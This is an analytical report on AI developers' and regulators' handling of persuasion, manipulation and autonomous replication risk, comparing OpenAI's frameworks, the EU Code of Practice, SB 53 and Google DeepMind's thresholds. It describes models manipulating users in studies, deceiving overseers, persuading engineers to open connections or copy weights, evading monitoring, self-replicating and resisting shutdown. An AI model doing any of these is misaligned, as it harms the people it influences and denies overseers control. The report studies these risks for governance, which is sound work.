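OpenAI has improved the last function in one respect. Anyone can compare two editions of the Model Spec and see which words changed in the political rule, whereas the beta framework's revision procedure was mostly internal. Changes to the campaigning ban are harder to follow. OpenAI defined the ban's central term in a help article that shows only how recently it was updated, and the usage policies' changelog does not mention the definition. The ban itself is worded identically in the October 2025 and November 2026 policies.

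Because persuasion is no longer a Tracked Category, OpenAI can leave persuasion scores out of any system card without breaking a commitment. The beta framework didn't require OpenAI to publish them either, but it did require OpenAI to rate models on persuasion for its own release decisions. Outsiders who want to know whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one now depend on researchers like Hackenburg and colleagues, who usually test models that people are already using.

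## Harmful manipulation in EU rules and OpenAI's 2026 compliance framework

OpenAI's framework no longer requires it to measure how persuasive a new model is, but EU rules may. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," which include large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

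Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a code of practice to help developers comply. In the final version, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, according to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can cite the Code to show that they are meeting their duties, but following it is not conclusive proof.

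### From six risks to four

The first draft, published in November 2024, had a single list of six risks, according to summaries by the law firms Latham & Watkins and DLA Piper (2024). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two lists. Signatories had to treat the five "selected" risks on the first list as systemic. They only had to consider those on the second, such as major accidents, surveillance and threats to economic stability, when deciding whether a model posed any further systemic risk.

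| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offense | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Listed | An example under loss of oversight | Part of loss of control |
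| Manipulation | Listed, with persuasion | Compulsory, if large-scale and harmful | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Listed | Compulsory, if large-scale and illegal | Optional |

Discrimination was the only risk to drop from the compulsory list altogether. In the final text it is one of many examples that signatories must draw on when listing possible risks themselves. They may conclude that it is not systemic for their model. The experts did not explain the change in the final text. One plausible reason is that a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. Persuasion fits that test better, because newer models have beaten human experts at it, which older models did not.

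The experts said they had looked for compromises between developers, civil society and others, but neither the second draft nor the final text identifies who objected to which risk. The list stayed in the Code, although the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, had noted in the second draft that it might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every developer, whether or not they sign the Code.

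Manipulation could qualify because the experts counted harm differently from OpenAI. Under the AI Act, damage to fundamental rights or to society is a harm in itself, so the harm from a manipulated election does not have to be measured in deaths or financial losses. Irreversibility was one consideration among several in the second draft, whereas OpenAI requires a harm to be either immediate or irremediable. The experts also asked only that methods of assessing a risk exist or "can reasonably be developed."

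The second draft allowed for risks that a developer can assess but not reduce. OpenAI had argued in April 2025 that many problems of persuasion need society-wide solutions. Under the draft, this would have been a reason to expect less of a developer's safeguards, but not to stop assessing the risk.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the Code was final. By then, the EU's experts had listed manipulation in at least two drafts. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had come out in March as the basis for the last round of drafting, and the European Commission had expected to publish the final text in May.

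The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The manipulation can use persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The code singles out multi-turn conversations and influence that people do not notice or cannot reasonably detect. It also mentions harm to democratic processes and the exploitation of people's protected characteristics.

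OpenAI's old category covered any ability to change people's minds, including through an accurate, open argument for a tax cut. Such an argument would be hard to describe as distortion, which the Code's definition requires. A scam against one pensioner would also fall outside that definition unless it was part of a much larger operation. A chatbot that talked a finance minister into a disastrous decision would qualify, even though it had persuaded only one person. The Code's attention to conversation fits the experimental evidence well, but its attention to personalized targeting fits less well.

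### What a signatory must do about manipulation

Before releasing a new chatbot model in the EU, a developer that has signed the Code must write scenarios of how manipulation could lead to harm, for example a group using the chatbot to talk to millions of voters before a referendum. It must also gather outside information, such as research literature and records of past incidents.

The developer then has to evaluate the model with at least state-of-the-art methods, and some of the testing must be open-ended. Samwald and colleagues include studies with human participants among their examples. The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and must try at least as hard as a realistic misuser would. For most risks, the experts consider 20 business days an appropriate minimum for testing. Qualified outsiders with no ties to the company must also test the model, unless the developer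 searched early and found nobody suitable, or the model is no riskier than an earlier one.

The developer uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate," so OpenAI could not refuse to make one on the ground that nobody can calculate the probability of a swung election.

The developer also has to define risk tiers, which work like the capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The tiers must be measurable, describe what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Code lets a signatory use other criteria if tiers do not suit a risk, but not for risks on the compulsory list, which includes harmful manipulation.

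Writing such tiers would be hard but possible. A tier such as "more persuasive than trained experts in written conversation" would be measurable, but the experiments with champion debaters suggest that current models have already reached it. The developer would also need a higher tier, perhaps defined by how long the effect lasts or by whether the model can persuade strangers to hand over large sums of money. These tiers would not show how close a model is to distorting a referendum, but the Code only requires that they be measurable and that the developer justify how it uses them.

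The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for anything its tests may have missed. If it is not, the developer must take appropriate measures before going ahead, such as keeping the model off the market, restricting it or withdrawing it. It must also add safeguards and assess the risk again. On paper, this restores the pre-release test of ability and the condition for release that persuasion lost when OpenAI moved it.

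The developer gives the AI Office the evidence in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include the results of all relevant tests, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

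The public may see much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A persuasion score that OpenAI would once have put in a system card could therefore go only to the regulator.

A developer can also skip some of the work, including the outside evaluation and the public summary, if its new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model." The reference can be any model that was on the market before the Code was published, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. For manipulation, OpenAI could in principle use GPT-4o, but it would need a current test of persuasion or manipulation to show that the new model scored no higher on relevant benchmarks.

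The Commission had little power to enforce any of this until August 2026. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, imposed the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 but delayed the penalties by a year. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Code is voluntary, any fine would be for breaking the act. A signatory without tiers could still argue that it had met the law some other way.

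### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, about two months before those powers began. It serves as the public summary of a fuller safety framework under EU rules and as the framework itself under California law.

OpenAI lists the Code's four compulsory risks. Its definitions of cyber offense and CBRN risk follow the Code almost word for word, but it defines harmful manipulation differently, as the "strategic distortion of human behavior," including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. This definition leaves out the Code's references to beliefs, important decision-makers, personalized targeting, multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot detect.

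OpenAI's framework therefore describes manipulation mainly as something that organized groups do with a model. The Code's definition also covers a chatbot that distorts its own users' beliefs in ordinary conversations, which OpenAI's misuse investigators are poorly placed to notice. OpenAI's definition does not exclude this case, since its list of examples is not exhaustive, but the framework does not address it.

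OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. The chapter on risk tiers has a heading for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI does not describe any tier under that heading. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says "this risk tier" may change substantially.

| | Cyber offense | CBRN | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
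|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of probability and severity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Tier 1 | Help no better than public resources, or some technical help with known attacks | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Reliable on complex tasks, but short of expert ability | None |
| Tier 2 | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades detection | None |
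| Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring | None |
| Status | In use for decisions | In use, with more research on nuclear and radiological risk | Exploratory, except for self-improvement | Exploratory |

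The loss of control column weakens OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI wrote tiers for that risk even though it calls most of them exploratory too and warns that they may change substantially. A new and poorly understood risk can evidently still have provisional tiers.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI reused its existing thresholds. The upper two tiers for cyber offense and CBRN closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The framework had no persuasion thresholds to copy because OpenAI had deleted them a year earlier. OpenAI could have started from the four levels in the framework's 2023 beta version, though they were vague.

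Nuclear and radiological risk is in a similar position to manipulation, although the table doesn't show it. OpenAI's upper CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, and for nuclear weapons it promises further research and consultation with national security officials. The Code treats CBRN as a single risk, so OpenAI can still point to a full set of tiers for it, but manipulation is a separate risk and its missing tiers are easy to see.

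OpenAI writes that many manipulation risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring," and not through model evaluations before deployment. In the chapter on tiers, it writes only that they "may be" best addressed this way.

This is a reasonable view for influence operations. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI banned a group of accounts of Russian origin promoting a supposed think tank (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much broader operation, which seems to have reached only small audiences.

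However, the Code requires both evaluation before release and monitoring. Monitoring also involves more than watching accounts, since signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than a reference model. Even monitoring, the approach OpenAI prefers, would thus involve letting outsiders test how manipulative its models can be. OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside evaluators.

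OpenAI's best defense is in the Code's introductory principles, where Samwald and colleagues write that assessment should be proportionate to the risk, and that a developer may use a more efficient method if it can demonstrate equal or better safety. OpenAI could argue that its investigators reduce manipulation more than any score would, but its published reports on influence operations are too selective to demonstrate this. Another of these principles calls for precaution where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, so the newness of the field is a weak excuse for leaving the assessment out.

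The confidential version may contain more, possibly including manipulation tiers that only the AI Office can see. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office their framework without redactions, and the public document is clearly incomplete. For instance, a full framework must include estimates of when the developer expects its models to exceed the highest tier they have reached, but OpenAI publishes no such estimate for any risk.

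The confidential version seems unlikely to contain tiers for manipulation that the summary leaves out. OpenAI was willing to publish tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where details are more useful to attackers. It also states publicly that it has not yet developed its approach to manipulation, which would be strange if the confidential version contained a finished one. If there are no tiers, OpenAI was not complying with the Code when it published the summary, though only the AI Office can tell, and OpenAI may have added tiers since.

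OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if any systemic risk, including manipulation, remains above acceptable levels. It decides whether a risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category, but it has neither tiers nor an estimate for manipulation. It therefore has no stated way to determine that a model is too manipulative to release.

The document is also in tension with OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion, though it does not strictly contradict them. In it, OpenAI defines systemic risks as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" and includes harmful manipulation among them, thirteen months after deciding that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe risks. The new document uses a much lower threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions. The law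 also required OpenAI to address the risk. Still, OpenAI can no longer treat manipulation as wholly outside its work on severe harm.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers much less of the subject. The lower threshold in OpenAI's document comes from SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

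That list does not include swinging an election or running an influence campaign, so most of what OpenAI once called persuasion falls outside the law. Fraud may be the exception, because the listed crimes include theft by false pretenses. If a model acting on its own took $10,000 from each victim, it would pass the law's threshold after 100,000 victims, compared with 20 million under the strict reading of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the law requires a single incident, and a court might not treat 100,000 separate frauds as one incident. If a criminal were directing the model, the law would probably not apply.

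OpenAI places such a case under loss of control, which it defines to include autonomous conduct that would be extortion or theft if a person did it. MakeMePay, its old test in which one model cons another out of money, would therefore be more relevant to loss of control than to manipulation. OpenAI does not mention fraud in its tiers for either category.

SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its published framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI makes the same promise for its whole Frontier Governance Framework, so it would presumably have to publish a reason if it removed harmful manipulation. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates, and material ones go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. Under the EU's rule, signatories must record how and why they changed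 their framework at every update, however small, but the full record goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

The California rule would have made little difference in April 2025, since OpenAI gave its reason for removing persuasion the day it made the change. The law requires a justification but sets no standard for its quality, so a sentence as general as OpenAI's might have been enough. The rule also applies to the document the developer designated under the law, so if OpenAI dropped another category from its Preparedness Framework and left the Frontier Governance Framework unchanged, it would probably not have to justify the change under SB 53.

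### The revision of the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is also about to change. On August 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first warnings about Astra, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." It plans to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures in one framework that covers training and deployment, and to involve outside organizations.

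The announcement focuses on what models do to computer systems during training and does not mention persuasion. OpenAI's new monitors look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. They would not detect a chatbot changing someone's vote. OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about a fifth as much computing power as the activity they watch. OpenAI also wants to reduce deception, by which it means models misleading the people who train and oversee them.

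The new focus on training gives OpenAI a reason to bring back one part of the old category, the test it sketched in 2023 of whether a model could persuade employees to copy its weights. OpenAI has since spent heavily on isolating its models from the internet and its internal networks, but a model could get around that isolation by persuading an engineer to open a connection. A test of persuasion aimed at staff would fit the planned framework even if OpenAI continued to cover persuasion in elections under other policies.

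Later statements have not gone in that direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify a new practice of requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers research, internal use and public release, including misuse at scale, but has no section on persuasion.

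It is also unclear who is doing the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

By early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published a revised Preparedness Framework, so Version 2, which leaves out persuasion, still applies. The Frontier Governance Framework may change sooner. OpenAI has promised to assess it at least once every 12 months from the dates when the California law and the EU Code took effect, so the assessment for California is due by the start of 2027. Tiers for manipulation are more likely to appear in the Frontier Governance Framework, because the Code requires them and the Commission can now ask to see them.

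## Google DeepMind's decision to add harmful manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its own safety framework. A model reaches the framework's capability threshold for harmful manipulation, called a Critical Capability Level, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while interacting with people, and this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale." "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The wording is the same in the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

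### Reasons and safeguards

Google DeepMind explained the addition even more briefly than OpenAI explained the removal. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the threshold put into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. They did not say why manipulation belonged among the severe risks, or why they were adding it then. Two months earlier, the EU had finalized its Code of Practice, which requires signatories to address the risk of manipulation. That may have been a reason, though Flynn and colleagues do not mention it.

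Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) distinguishes the harm of being manipulated, which damages a person's ability to reason, from the harm that follows. The framework covers only the second kind, which includes economic, physical and psychological harm as well as "democratic degradation." Google DeepMind does not define severe harm in deaths or dollars, so damage to an election can count directly, which it cannot under OpenAI's definition. But nobody outside the company can tell how much damage counts as severe.

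Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each capability threshold to warn that a model may soon reach it. If a model reaches the capability threshold, the company may not release it widely until an internal body accepts a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The safeguards may include safety training, monitoring, action against accounts and user verification. OpenAI relies on much the same tools for persuasion, but Google DeepMind would have to judge before release whether they were good enough. In making that judgment, it may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less protected.

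The company also recommends a security standard for the weights of a model that reaches the threshold. It decided against a costlier standard because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI made a similar point about society-wide remedies when it removed persuasion. Google DeepMind's conclusion is more modest and easier to defend. It treats slow harm and social defenses as reasons to spend less on security, but not as reasons to stop testing.

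The April 2026 revision, version 3.1, raised that security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (unrelated to OpenAI's Tracked Categories) for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind wrote such levels for CBRN weapons and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation, which is now the only risk whose threshold is still labeled "exploratory." A lower level would suit manipulation because a model could do considerable damage to public debate without causing severe harm.

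### How the company tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, false promises or invented urgency (propensity), and how often people change their beliefs or behavior after talking to it (efficacy). The company relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people online. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was told to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and could then donate to a related cause or sign a petition. To measure the chatbot's propensity to manipulate, the company counted manipulative techniques in these conversations and in simulated ones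 where a second chatbot played the user.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group read cards. The other two groups talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal for at least five exchanges. The model was instructed to use manipulative techniques with one of these groups and not to deceive anyone in the other.

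| Subject | Decision | Test of behavior | Result compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Sign a petition; donate part of a bonus | Both versions of the model changed more beliefs and won more signatures, but not more donations |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe and a risky fund | Ask for an adviser; invest a bonus | Both versions changed more beliefs and got more people to invest |
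| Health | Which of two invented supplements to prefer | Ask for an adviser; give up a bonus for a trial | The manipulative version changed more people's minds; neither had a clear effect on behavior |

The model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 percent of its replies about policy when it was instructed to, and in 8.8 percent when it was not, yet it was often about equally effective either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other groups with more. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple comparisons. Still, counting manipulative phrases is a poor substitute for asking people what they think.

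Results for Indian participants also differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. The 610-person study in the Gemini 3 Pro report was conducted in the UK, so it provides little evidence of how the model would affect users in India.

### Results for Gemini 3 and later models

Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and judged the model acceptable for release.

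Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. Google DeepMind promised to monitor this and explore further safeguards, but it kept its verdict because it saw no evidence that the extra manipulation worked.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the model's highest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's and below the alert threshold. The ratio divides the odds that someone changes their mind after talking to the model by the odds after reading the cards. If 20 percent of card readers changed their minds, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that 47 percent of the people who talked to the model did. If 1 percent of card readers did, it would mean 3.5 percent. The model card gives the ratio but not the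 underlying percentages.

Neither document gives the score that would trigger an alert, so outsiders cannot work out the margin. Google DeepMind disclosed more about its cyberattack tests. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold, but none of 13 harder ones, which the company took as confirmation that the model was below the capability threshold.

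In September 2026 Google withheld a more powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Manipulation does not seem to have been the reason. If Argon had reached the manipulation threshold, the company would have had to assess safeguards against manipulation, but the chapter on misuse safeguards in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections only on cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The report does have 15 pages on manipulation, including a section on independent outside testing, compared with about three pages for Gemini 3 Pro.

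### Whether anyone can measure persuasion before release

The AI safety researcher who defended OpenAI's decision in Fortune argued that malicious persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. Google DeepMind has now done such evaluations for several models. It tested multiple versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, using people rather than only simulated users. xAI also assessed Grok 4.20 for harmful manipulation (*Grok 4.20 System Card*, 2026). Cost is a weak objection too, since a study of 610 people is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and Google DeepMind has published its study materials for others to use.

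The scores are harder to interpret. The tests do not meet OpenAI's requirement that tests closely track the potential for severe harm. Participants had at most a few pounds or dollars at stake, because researchers cannot ethically do them real harm. The main belief scores measure how many people moved, not how far. Someone who went from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale would count as having switched sides, although the threshold refers to "substantial" change.

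The comparison with cards is also unreliable because it depends on how persuasive the cards are. In the health studies, the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from a focus group, and this made the model look weaker. A company could therefore lower its model's score by writing more persuasive cards.

However, Google DeepMind has a similar problem with biological weapons, where it concedes that model evaluations are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm." It still runs these evaluations and leaves the final judgment to experts. OpenAI also tests for biological risks that it cannot reproduce in an experiment. The gap between score and harm is therefore a reason to treat persuasion scores cautiously, but it does not explain why a company would stop collecting them.

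The timing of the assessments is a more serious weakness. After a model's first release, Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment only if a new version seems meaningfully more capable, which it judges partly from general benchmarks. Given the gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested, an update could make Gemini more persuasive without raising its benchmark scores much, and the company might not notice.

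### How the scope differs from OpenAI's old category

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the addition as a new category for "persuasiveness." It only partly overlaps with OpenAI's old persuasion category, though Axios' description makes the two sound alike.

| | OpenAI's persuasion category | Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold |
|---|---|---|
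| Kind of influence | Any persuasion, including honest argument | Manipulation, though the test counts any change of mind |
| Form | Articles, messages and conversations | Interactions with the model |
| Source of the danger | Mostly misuse, but also a model persuading its developer's own staff | Misuse by people |
| Subjects tested | Politics, everyday opinions, simulated fraud | Policy, finance, health |
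| Levels | Four | One |

Google DeepMind's researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, which excludes honest argument from evidence. They cannot separate the two when they measure results, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy." A model that persuaded people with accurate facts would score high on a test for manipulation. The test is therefore broader than the definition, and arguably better suited to current models, which persuade mainly by presenting a lot of information.

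The restriction to interactions leaves out much of what worried OpenAI. If a network of fake accounts uses Gemini to write posts, the people who read them never interact with the model. That case seems to fall outside the threshold, and the human studies do not test for it. For Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers partly filled the gap by sending about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. They found few overtly harmful replies, but this tested what the model refuses to write, not how well its writing persuades readers.

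Google DeepMind's threshold also does not cover a chatbot that influences its users without anyone misusing it, whether because of its developer's choices or its own aims. The company's rules on models that evade human control might cover a chatbot acting on its own aims. Neither company's category was designed for influence that results from the developer's choices, although this is the more likely danger according to the earlier election calculation.

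Google DeepMind covers money and health directly, whereas OpenAI tested fraud only in a game between two models. Google DeepMind also measures both what people believe and what they do, which diverged in the petition experiments.

### How much the threshold changes

A skeptic could say that Google DeepMind has added a category without accepting any real constraint. No Gemini model has come near the threshold in published results, and manipulation has not visibly delayed a release. The framework refers to "identified" high-stakes contexts but does not list them, and the company would choose specific safeguards only once a model reached the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomed the April revision overall but called the governance section thin, noting that it does not explain who can block a release or what happens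 when internal teams disagree.

Most of this criticism is fair, and it also applies to OpenAI's old category, which never stopped a release either. Both categories have mainly produced information. Without the new one, the public would probably not know that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than its predecessor. Outsiders can also hold the company to its threshold. If a future model scores far above 3.6, Google DeepMind will have to raise an alert or explain why it did not.

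Google DeepMind could make the threshold more meaningful by publishing the alert score and naming a safeguard in advance. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes one candidate, tested in a study where 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model. Models told to argue for the theory raised belief in it about as readily as others lowered it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. A developer could build in that constraint and test before release whether users can remove it.

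The same study suggests that a company's risk categories may not show how its models behave. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released after dropping persuasion from its framework, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. The research organization FAR.AI reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had become worse. Both findings concern the models' willingness to persuade rather than their ability, and a model that usually refuses may still be very persuasive once a user gets past the refusal.

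## Autonomous replication in three developers' frameworks

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, get the money or computing power to keep running there, and carry on without human help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set a threshold for it in their first safety frameworks and later dropped that threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic kept a weaker version rather than removing the risk entirely, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

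### Why replication had a threshold

Most safeguards after release depend on the developer controlling the computers its model runs on. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because the copies ran on its own service. A developer could not withdraw a model that had set up copies of itself elsewhere and was paying its own bills. The same is true of an open-weight model that someone has downloaded, but the self-copying model would not need a person to run it.

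OpenAI's beta framework put replication in a category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that autonomy would let people run large-scale misuse that adapts and resists shutdown, and that a model needs autonomy before it can steal its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources. One way for a model to reach Medium was to complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or finishing a job on the freelance site Fiverr. A model reached Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instructions, steal its own weights despite current security, or do AI research entirely on its own.

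The High level was only about machine-learning research, so OpenAI had no warning level for replication between renting a server and surviving independently.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, used an earlier warning. A model needed stricter safeguards once it showed "early signs" of self-replication, defined as an overall success rate of 50 percent on a list of test tasks. A score is easier to check than OpenAI's description. But because Anthropic defined the ability by the score, a model that fell short only because testers had not elicited its best performance would count as lacking the ability. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, set a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

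### How OpenAI split its category

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI divided Model Autonomy into three risks. AI self-improvement remained a Tracked Category, while replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out something like a long cyberattack without human direction) became Research Categories. OpenAI explained that the threat models for these last two were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive, and that both "could qualify in the future." This explanation is more useful than the one OpenAI gave for persuasion because it identifies what is missing, which is a mature threat model.

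OpenAI also greatly narrowed its definition of replication. Under version 2, a model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, all without using abilities that the framework already tracks. A model that supported itself with honest freelance work and copied itself onto rented servers would have been rated Critical in 2023. Under version 2, it would not even fit the Research Category unless it could also commit crimes that killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

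Leaving out abilities tracked elsewhere makes some sense, since a model that breaks into servers to host its copies belongs under cybersecurity, where OpenAI has thresholds and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the old threshold for a model stealing its own weights still applied under cybersecurity. But once hacking and biological weapons are excluded, what remains is mostly crimes such as fraud and extortion. A model that funded itself through scams would have to be persuasive, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same revision.

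Mowshowitz agreed that replication and long-range autonomy were distinct threats, but he thought it "very clearly not true" that they were too immature to track. He cited RepliBench, a new set of replication tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that models were already close to replicating autonomously. He also objected that OpenAI was preparing only for dangers it could describe in detail, and he thought this approach was doomed for replication in particular.

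The developers disagree about whether a developer must be able to trace how a replicating model would cause mass harm, or whether losing the ability to switch the model off is reason enough to track replication. OpenAI came close to the second view in 2023, when it justified its threshold by the difficulty of controlling such a model. That view seems stronger for replication than for most risks, because a developer that cannot switch a model off loses its main remedy for harms it failed to foresee.

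OpenAI kept self-improvement in the framework but raised the threshold for the Critical level. Its 2023 example of a Critical model was one that could independently find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency. Under version 2, the model must be a superhuman research agent or must have sped up progress to five times the 2024 pace for several months. Mowshowitz considered all three of the old Critical abilities emergencies, even though they fall well short of a superhuman researcher. For a model at High in self-improvement, version 2 requires only security controls, with no safeguards against misuse before release.

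### The way back into the framework

OpenAI gave each Research Category a "potential response." Replication is the only one whose response is conversion to a Tracked Category. OpenAI's policies contain no equivalent for persuasion.

OpenAI did not specify whether a test score, an incident, a finished threat model or something else would trigger the conversion. Replication would presumably also have to meet the framework's five criteria. If OpenAI waited until a model could replicate, it would have to write thresholds and design safeguards for a model that already could. A trigger set well below that point, like Anthropic's old "early signs," would leave time for both.

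The duty to review Research Categories is also loose, because OpenAI promised periodic reviews without setting an interval or naming a team to do them. Under the beta framework, the Preparedness team was responsible for researching, testing and forecasting risks. OpenAI may since have disbanded that team, though Constantin reports that it disputes this. If it did, work on the Research Categories would probably suffer more than work on the Tracked Categories, because OpenAI must test the Tracked Categories before each major release, while a late review of the Research Categories doesn't hold anything up.

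Zach Stein-Perlman nevertheless wrote in AI Lab Watch that the new status "seems good," although he worried that models might undermine safeguards in ways that would be hard to notice.

### A Research Category in a release dispute

Long-range autonomy soon affected a release. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). The company had no definitive evidence that the coding model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

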